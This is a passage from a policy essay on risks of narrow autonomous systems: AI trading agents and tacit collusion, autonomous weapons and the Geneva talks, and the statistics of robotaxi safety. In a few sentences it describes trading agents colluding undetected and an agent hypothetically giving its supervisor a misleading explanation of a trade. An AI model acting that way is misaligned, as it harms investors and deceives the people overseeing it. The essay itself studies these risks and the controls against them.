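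All of these results come from models and simulations. They show that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, but not how much of it occurs in real markets, where competitors use different methods and conditions keep changing.

### What the Bank of England expects

Officials at the Bank of England have become more worried about AI traders. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, gave a speech about "deep trading agents" that human traders might not fully understand (Hall, 2024). He warned that these agents could collude undetected or make prices more volatile (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank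 was telling members of Parliament that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June. She opened her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), by saying that the length of software task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and might now be doubling faster still. She was concerned that many firms could deploy trading agents trained in similar ways on similar data. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports her argument that such agents could all react to a shock in the same way at once. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash, when separate firms' programs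 stopped trading at the same time. Opposing weapons that respond to each other automatically could escalate by a related process.

In November Hall warned again that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the ease of buying or selling without moving the price) (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee met a week later, and the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) concentrates on operational risk. Committee members judged that as agents take on more complex tasks with little human involvement, alone or in groups, they become more likely to act in ways that developers and users did not intend. The members called for strong access controls and monitoring.

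The committee also considered how agents could affect markets even if they all work as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. To study this, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, are running Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

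The committee thinks that, for now, such agents have only limited use in the most important financial functions. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports this. Of the firms that completed it in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all parts of a financial business, not just trading. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Breeden said in June that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks.

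Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but they also know how much of the job depends on trust between people. Their account of the present is compatible with the Bank's preparations for a change that might come quickly. How long it will be before agents could replace them is harder to judge, because AI has recently often moved faster than people in a field expected.

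### Whether the new agents are still narrow

Older trading programs are narrow, and so are the learning programs in the collusion studies, which can only choose a price or the size of a trade. Constantin reports that Breeden is concerned about newer agents that pursue goals and make decisions with much less supervision than the algorithmic trading that has driven markets for years. That description doesn't limit the agents to a single kind of task.

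Many such agents would probably contain a general language model. A firm might connect one to news, company accounts, email and a trading account and tell it to manage a portfolio. If the model is highly competent, the system has all three properties and belongs in RT3 under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, even if its owner uses it only for trading. The firm could restrict it to reading market data and sending orders of limited size. Its actions would then be as narrow as an ordinary trading program's, but it could still draw on general knowledge to choose them, and changing its permissions later could immediately widen them.

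Unlike a program that only outputs orders, a general agent could in principle message another firm's agent or give its supervisor a misleading explanation of a trade. It can also make ordinary mistakes outside its owner's main line of business. Older trading firms tended to write their own programs, but if many firms build on the same few models, their agents may share behaviors that no firm chose.

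### Limits before an order reaches the market

The main American control is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted six months after the Flash Crash. It makes brokers responsible for every order that goes to an exchange through them. A broker must have automatic checks that block orders with implausible prices or sizes, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

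The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight checked orders going into SMARS but did not adequately check those coming out. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost almost $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened. It fixed only that system. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the new code could have prevented the router's failure. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule.

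These limits work best against one firm's runaway program. They would have done much less in the Flash Crash, because the fund could afford the sale and split it into small orders. A minimum price would have helped, but setting one was up to the fund manager.

### Testing and kill functions

The European Union puts more emphasis on how firms develop and supervise their programs. Since January 2018, its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, and the detailed rules under it have required firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market and introduce them under preset limits. Firms must retest after substantial changes, monitor trading in real time, and have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also have a control that disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated trades until a person switches it back on.

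That last provision could have stopped Knight's Power Peg within seconds, without anyone understanding the fault. But someone has to decide to use a kill function, and Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect, so they kept trying to repair a system that was losing millions of dollars a minute. Cancelling orders also leaves a firm holding whatever it has already bought. And if many firms used their kill switches at once, they would cause the same kind of mass withdrawal from the market that made share prices collapse to a cent in 2010.

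### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers stop trading for everyone. Under rules in use since 2013, American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The older market-wide breakers did not trigger in the Flash Crash because they required a fall of at least 10%, and the main index they followed fell about 9%. A newer mechanism also pauses trading in a single share if its price moves too far from its recent average.

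These controls suit a spiral in which programs react to each other, because no one has to identify the cause. They are poor at catching a fault at a single firm. Knight was buying some shares while selling others, so the index showed little sign of trouble. A breaker can also make traders rush to sell before it closes the market. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it after it ended trading early on two of the first four days.

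Breeden said in June that the Bank was considering new circuit breakers or kill switches for a market meltdown caused by faulty AI. Existing breakers would respond to such a meltdown in shares, so new ones would help most in markets that have none. Many bonds and currencies trade directly between dealers, so no single exchange can pause them.

### Why tacit collusion gets through

Tacit collusion doesn't trigger any of these controls. The programs send orders of normal size at plausible prices, their owners make money, and the market looks calm. Testing one firm's program alone won't reveal collusion either, because it arises only when programs trade with each other. The law has a similar gap, because competition authorities in the United States and the European Union generally need evidence of an agreement or other coordination between companies, and similar behaviour alone is usually not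 enough.

Regulators could require firms to test learning programs in a simulated market against copies of themselves and of common rivals. They could then force one program to compete harder, as Calvano and colleagues did, and watch whether the others retaliate. This test would find collusion that depends on retaliation, but it would miss the kind that Dou, Goldstein and Ji call artificial stupidity, in which the programs don't retaliate. To detect that kind, a regulator would have to compare profits or prices with what real competition would produce, which is easy in a simulation where the competitive outcome is known but very difficult in an actual market.

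The proposed rule for two-property systems would not close the gap as it stands. A developer seeking approval in RT2 would have to show that its own program is unlikely to cause major harm, and it could honestly do so for a program that becomes harmful only alongside other programs. Liability based on fault has the same weakness. It suits the Knight case, where the SEC could list what the firm had neglected, but investors who lose money to tacit collusion may find that every firm involved tested its program carefully and followed the rules.

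## What happens when the narrow autonomous system is a weapon?

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon finds, chooses and attacks targets without further human action. Like a trading program, it can do its job with very little generality, but its job is to destroy things and kill people, so making it more competent removes only part of the danger. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. In November 2026 they agreed to continue until 2028, without committing to a treaty.

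### Who chooses the target

For armed forces and lawyers, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether the weapon or a person chooses the target. Missiles have steered themselves toward targets for decades, and many drones can fly a route without a pilot, but neither ability makes a weapon autonomous in this sense. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where "engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, time its shot and guide itself in, but it attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

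A weapon that will attack unless a human supervisor stops it is still autonomous. Writers on the subject describe a person who must approve each attack as "in the loop", and one who can only interrupt as "on the loop".

A weapon can choose its own targets with very little generality. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar signals and destroys the radars that emit them, so it needs to recognise only one kind of signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the Harpy already meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. A newer drone might use a camera and a neural network to recognise tanks or trucks, but its list of targets is still short. It would also be strong on intelligence if it could tell those targets from everything else as well as a trained soldier can.

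Recent wars have involved several weapons whose autonomy is uncertain. Russia began using the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut all radio contact. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Its drones could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal and could identify and prioritise targets, but operators selected the final target groups, which makes the drones semi-autonomous under the American definition.

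The Turkish Kargu-2 is the most disputed case. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person is supposed to carry out its strikes. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can complete a whole mission alone. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, so the armed forces that buy the Altius may be using an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

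These disputes are hard to settle because whether a weapon attacks without human approval can depend on a setting or an order. Investigators may be able to work out from a wrecked drone what it could do, but not necessarily whether anyone approved its last attack. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists told the Associated Press that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that no army has yet widely used them this way.

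### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures involve the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can recommend an attack for its crew to approve, or fire automatically unless the crew intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base, and its software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado should have answered the battery's electronic challenge automatically, but its identification equipment probably wasn't working. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both British airmen.

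The British board of inquiry found that the software's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered threats from around the world and not just those Iraq had. The crew had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment had yet to arrive.

On 2 April another battery wrongly reported an incoming ballistic missile and shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's record in the war and found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

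Over-trust matters for any rule that relies on human approval. The crew that fired on the Tornado made the decision themselves, but they had only a minute to respond to a frightening message and no independent way to check it. A more accurate system would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also give its operators less practice at catching them and more reason to approve whatever it recommends.

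### Conditions unlike the test range

The Patriot's designers prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 American and allied Patriot units, so the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

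When observations of friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of alarms false. Suppose the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations. Over three million observations during a war, it will raise about three false alarms. If it also detects nine real missiles, a quarter of its twelve alarms are false. If it detects 900 real missiles instead, only about a third of one percent of its alarms are false. A test that measures the error rate accurately can therefore still mislead operators about how far to trust an alarm.

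Enemies also change the conditions on purpose. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys, false signals and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. Its directive requires testing against opponents who adapt. This is sensible, but testers can only imitate tricks they have thought of.

A malfunctioning weapon may also be impossible to recall. If a drone is out of radio contact, its owners can't correct or stop it, so they have lost control of it in the ordinary sense. Because the drone is narrow, it can't copy itself or refuel, so the danger lasts until it attacks something or runs out of power.

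### Weapons that react to each other

A third Patriot incident, on 24 March 2003, hurt nobody. An American Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the jet's warning equipment warned its pilot of a hostile battery. He fired a missile at the radar and hit it. Each side reacted to a signal from the other's equipment much as it had been trained to.

Opposing autonomous weapons could go through a similar exchange much faster and without human involvement. For example, one side's drones might move closer to identify a ship, the ship's defences might treat this as an attack and shoot them down, and the remaining drones might respond by striking the ship, all without either government deciding to fight. In the Flash Crash, trading programs also reacted to each other's reactions, but market operators could pause trading for five seconds and later cancel the worst trades. Nobody can pause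 both sides of a military confrontation or undo the sinking of a ship.

There is little evidence for this danger. In a war game that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A game with a few dozen players can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. Armed forces also keep the rules their weapons follow secret, so neither side can test its system against the real behaviour of the other's.

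Better sensors would prevent some misunderstandings, including one like the F-16 incident, but they would not help if both systems correctly detected a minor clash and responded exactly as their commanders had planned. Requiring human approval for the first shot would slow things down, though each side would worry that its opponent had no such requirement.

### Weapons that work as ordered

The failures described so far are all unintended. A weapon can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants, since the user may want to murder civilians. In that case a more capable weapon does more harm, because a drone that recognises people more reliably will kill more of its user's targets.

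Autonomy removes the need for a pilot. Ukraine's president said Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones, each with its own operator. Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems commanded by one person. If that works as the company describes, the size of an attack depends on how many drones someone can buy rather than how many trained people will take part. Large atrocities have usually needed many participants, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others. Aguirre makes the same point about people who want chemical weapons but would struggle to recruit chemists.

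The testing and approval that armed forces use to prevent malfunctions do not protect against deliberate massacres. The American directive on autonomous weapons aims to reduce unintended engagements, which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, so a massacre that a commander ordered would not count. The laws against war crimes would still apply to the commander, but a terrorist group would ignore both those laws and the approval process. Governments could restrict the manufacture and sale of autonomous weapons designed to attack people, which would raise the cost of obtaining them. A determined group might still build a cruder weapon from ordinary drones and image-recognition software, which would remain on sale.

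### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take precautions to limit civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under existing law, a commander can't release a weapon into a busy town if it can't tell a bus from a troop carrier. Jurist reports that Russia contends this law is sufficient, while the United States has favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions in a treaty. Most governments at the 2026 conference replied that the drafters of humanitarian law had not designed it for automated targeting.

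The majority's best argument is that a narrow weapon can't judge whether an attack is lawful. Whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on circumstances that no one can list in advance, and so does whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. A weapon needs little generality to recognise a tank, but it may need a great deal to judge whether destroying the tank at that moment is lawful.

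Defenders of existing law can answer that the commander makes the judgement beforehand, by choosing where and when to release the weapon. That is a good answer for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but it gets weaker as the search covers a larger area or lasts longer. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

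The argument about accountability is based on this uncertainty. A court normally has to find some form of guilty mind to convict someone of a war crime, so if no one foresaw an error, there may be nobody to convict. The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and the state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces. But autonomy widens this accountability gap because machines make more of the decisions that people used to answer for.

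There is also a humanitarian case for the weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that AI can allow precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot, having no need to protect itself, could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. But much of the gain in precision comes from guidance, which a semi-autonomous weapon can also have while a person chooses the target. To justify letting the weapon choose, its supporters would have to show that it chooses better than people do under realistic conditions, and there is little public evidence of that. Their argument is more persuasive where jamming prevents remote control and the alternative is to shell the whole area.

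A binding treaty could limit autonomous weapons without banning all of them. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament meetings, records one delegation's proposal to prohibit systems that are unpredictable or don't allow meaningful human control. A treaty based on this proposal could permit a ship's missile defences but limit how long and how widely a weapon may search for targets after a person's last decision. Existing law sets no figures for the time or area, and a treaty would be most useful if it did.

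### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. It has five protocols on particular weapons, including one that banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The members' expert group had finished its preparatory work on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the group agreed on a set of elements for an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN General Assembly had called for those elements "with a view to future negotiations". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the review conference, which opened on 16 November, launch those negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or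 were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank from its initial form, a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

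The conference adopted the weaker text on 21 November. According to Jurist, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The states put off that choice until the drafting is complete, so Russia or the United States could take part for two years and still veto a treaty at the end.

Accounts differ over who was responsible. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy organisation Lex International, blames both countries for weakening the text but says the final objections came from Russia. The advocacy groups in ABC News' report hold Russia mainly responsible. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

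Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines and agreed on a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness, though it could still discourage companies in member countries from making or selling such weapons.

### The American directive

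The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the original version didn't require a person in the loop. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

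Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. They check that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request instructions if it can't. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

The exemptions from senior review are wide, covering semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against urgent attacks by objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, despite the Patriot's record, although the directive's rules on testing and training would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not cover the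 CIA, which has used armed drones.

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. One problem for any update is deciding what counts as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as one, even if separate drones carry out the attacks. Some of that software may soon contain general language models, and a system built around such a model might no longer be narrow. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

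Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would legally require the review process, create a record of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon office responsible for realistic testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A congressional watchdog found that AI weapons projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a series of early deadlines reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare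 Command* (2026).

### Rules without a test of intelligence

The American directive and the Geneva talks both classify weapons by what they do and how much control people keep, not by how intelligent they are. Under the American definition, a crude drone that attacks anything shaped roughly like a truck is autonomous, while an expert target-recognition system is semi-autonomous if an operator selects each target. Testers assess competence later, when they check that a weapon is reliable enough for its intended use.

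Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, improving the crude drone to expert level would move it from RT1 to the stricter RT2, as with a self-driving car. The same improvement would make approval easier under the directive. The directive's approach makes more sense for malfunctions, since the crude drone is more likely to hit a school bus, but the institute's makes more sense for deliberate misuse, because a murderer would prefer the better drone.

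A law based on capability profiles might not cover either drone, because governments often exempt weapons from general AI legislation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts military systems. Even if the law did cover weapons, the authority judging a weapon's safety would often belong to the government that wanted to buy it.

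## Can the risk of a two-property system be given a number?

A developer would have to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level before releasing a system in RT2, the Future of Life Institute's tier for two-property systems. Driverless taxis are the best test of whether anyone could do this, because they do one job, their failures are easy to see, and American companies must report their crashes to the government. The evidence on injuries is now good, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to learn much about deaths. The risk from oracles and weak general agents is even harder to measure, because they have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile driven.

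### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − *p* and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with exactly that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

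Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* must be about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing that they match the rate of reported crashes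 would take 1.6 million without a crash.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, and one death during testing would raise it to about 435 million. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers. No developer can drive that far before releasing a product, yet RT2 requires approval before release. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

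### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies the same probability by itself *n* times. This is valid only if the conditions and the car stay the same and each mile is independent of the others.

Conditions vary a great deal. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, notes that the cities in its safety data get no appreciable snow, so another 300 million miles there would provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

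The software also changes, and strictly speaking, each new version starts again from zero miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is reasonable if updates rarely make the cars worse, but then the result depends on how well the company tests its updates as well as on the miles.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Human drivers make different mistakes, but ten thousand robotaxis may run the same program, so a faulty update could cause the same error in all of them on the same day. For that kind of failure, each update counts as one trial, however many miles the cars drive. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 harmless updates to show that fewer than one in 100 is dangerous.

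The latest *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that a car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. If so, a fleet's crash rate could change as it grows and its cars meet each other more often, even on the same streets with the same software. In November 2026, a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left three people injured, one with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). Police were still investigating, so the cause is unclear.

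### The crash record

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same metropolitan areas and years, excluding freeways. A direct comparison would have been unfair because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 22%, including the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

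Waymo publishes its own comparison, using a method its researchers described in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper. It also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises.

| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate |
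|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same metropolitan areas | All crashes 68% lower; injury crashes 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most | Injury crashes 82% lower; crashes that set off an airbag 82% lower; serious injury or death 95% lower |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against drivers in general | Property-damage claims 88% lower; injury claims 92% lower |

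The reductions are large and fairly consistent. The 95% reduction in Waymo's data means about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The IIHS sample included only three crashes that injured cyclists, which is too few to confirm that result. Its data are compatible with a cyclist injury crash rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than three times it.

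The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have expected only about 1.1. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo's later total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's calculation applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them.

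Injury figures somewhat overstate how safely driverless cars drive, because some of the cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't fully explain the lower injury figures, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

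A regulator enforcing RT2 would also have to specify how to count injury crashes before setting a limit. The IIHS and Waymo studies agree on the percentage reduction in these crashes but not on the rate itself. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 0.28 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 0.67. The company counts minor injuries that people probably wouldn't have reported, and raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. Both methods are defensible, but a car could pass a limit of 0.5 under one and fail it under the other.

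All these rates are for Waymo. It publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the competitors' cars crash, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Jang's study covers every company, but without mileage it can show only which kinds of crash are common. A law could easily fix this by requiring companies to report their mileage.

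### Why the operating area matters

A robotaxi company limits the places, road types and weather in which its cars may drive without a human driver. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, or operating area. These limits make a crash rate meaningful, because the miles already driven resemble the miles to come and researchers can compare the cars with human drivers in the same place.

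Crash rates depend heavily on location. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company whose cars drove exactly as well as the local humans could cut its rate by about three-quarters just by moving to Phoenix. The IIHS study could match areas only roughly. Its San Francisco figures for human drivers included Oakland, where Waymo did not operate, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

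Waymo's advantage also varied by city. The IIHS researchers found a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, though based on only two crashes. An authority would therefore do better to approve a driverless car for a stated area than for a whole country. When the company wanted to add freeways or a snowy city, it could start with a few supervised cars and build a separate record there.

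Within a tested area, the risk of ordinary crashes and injuries can be given a numerical bound, but the risk of deaths can be given only a partial one. Miles driven provide almost no bound on the risk of the whole fleet failing at once.

Other narrow autonomous systems are harder to measure. A trading program can have an operating area, such as a single market with a cap on its orders, and the cap helps limit its owner's losses. But harm to the market can be bounded only partially at best, because years of calm trading are poor evidence of what will happen on the rare occasions when other programs all react at once. Autonomous weapons are even harder to measure, because their error rate on a test range doesn't bound their error rate in a war, where the enemy adapts.

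### Numbers from analysis instead of experience

The institute modelled RT2 on the nuclear industry's one-in-a-million limit on yearly meltdown risk. No company could show that it meets this limit just by observing reactors. By the rule of three, that would take 3 million years of operation without a meltdown, and the world's reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, with several meltdowns.

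Engineers calculate the risk that a reactor will overheat by listing the ways it could happen, estimating how often each part fails, and combining the results. If a cooling system has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year and its backup has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance of losing both that year is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. The risk is much higher if a single event, such as a flood, could disable both.

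A quantitative safety case applies the same approach to AI. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks for a probability that something will go wrong, and a reason to believe that probability. Waymo says it makes a safety case before releasing its software by listing hazards, setting a standard for each and testing the software against those standards. Simulation supplies some of the evidence that miles driven can't. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, but only for the kinds of crash that human drivers already have.

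A risk estimate for such a system is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers have overlooked a serious hazard, a calculated risk of one in a million is not believable, however carefully they did the arithmetic.

Formal verification is meant to replace estimates with proof. A programmer states a property in mathematical terms, such as "no order exceeds $1 million", and proves that the program has it for every possible input. The institute reserves formal verification for RT3, but it could also help put a number on the risk of systems in RT2. The proof covers only the stated property, so a trading program with a proven limit on each order could still cause a crash with thousands of small ones.

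Bengio and colleagues judged in July 2026 that neither formal verification nor numerical bounds on behaviour can yet give strong assurance about frontier systems. They hope further work will produce practical methods, including proofs about the code and containment around a model. AI may speed up this research, as Claude Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests. But proving that an oracle will never help anyone make a weapon also requires a mathematical definition of "help", and no one knows how to write one.

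### Oracles

For an oracle, a conversation is the closest equivalent to a mile driven. If a developer recorded 3 billion conversations and knew of no disaster, the rule of three would put the risk below one in a billion per conversation. That would be little reassurance for a service with a billion conversations a day, and the calculation would also be wrong.

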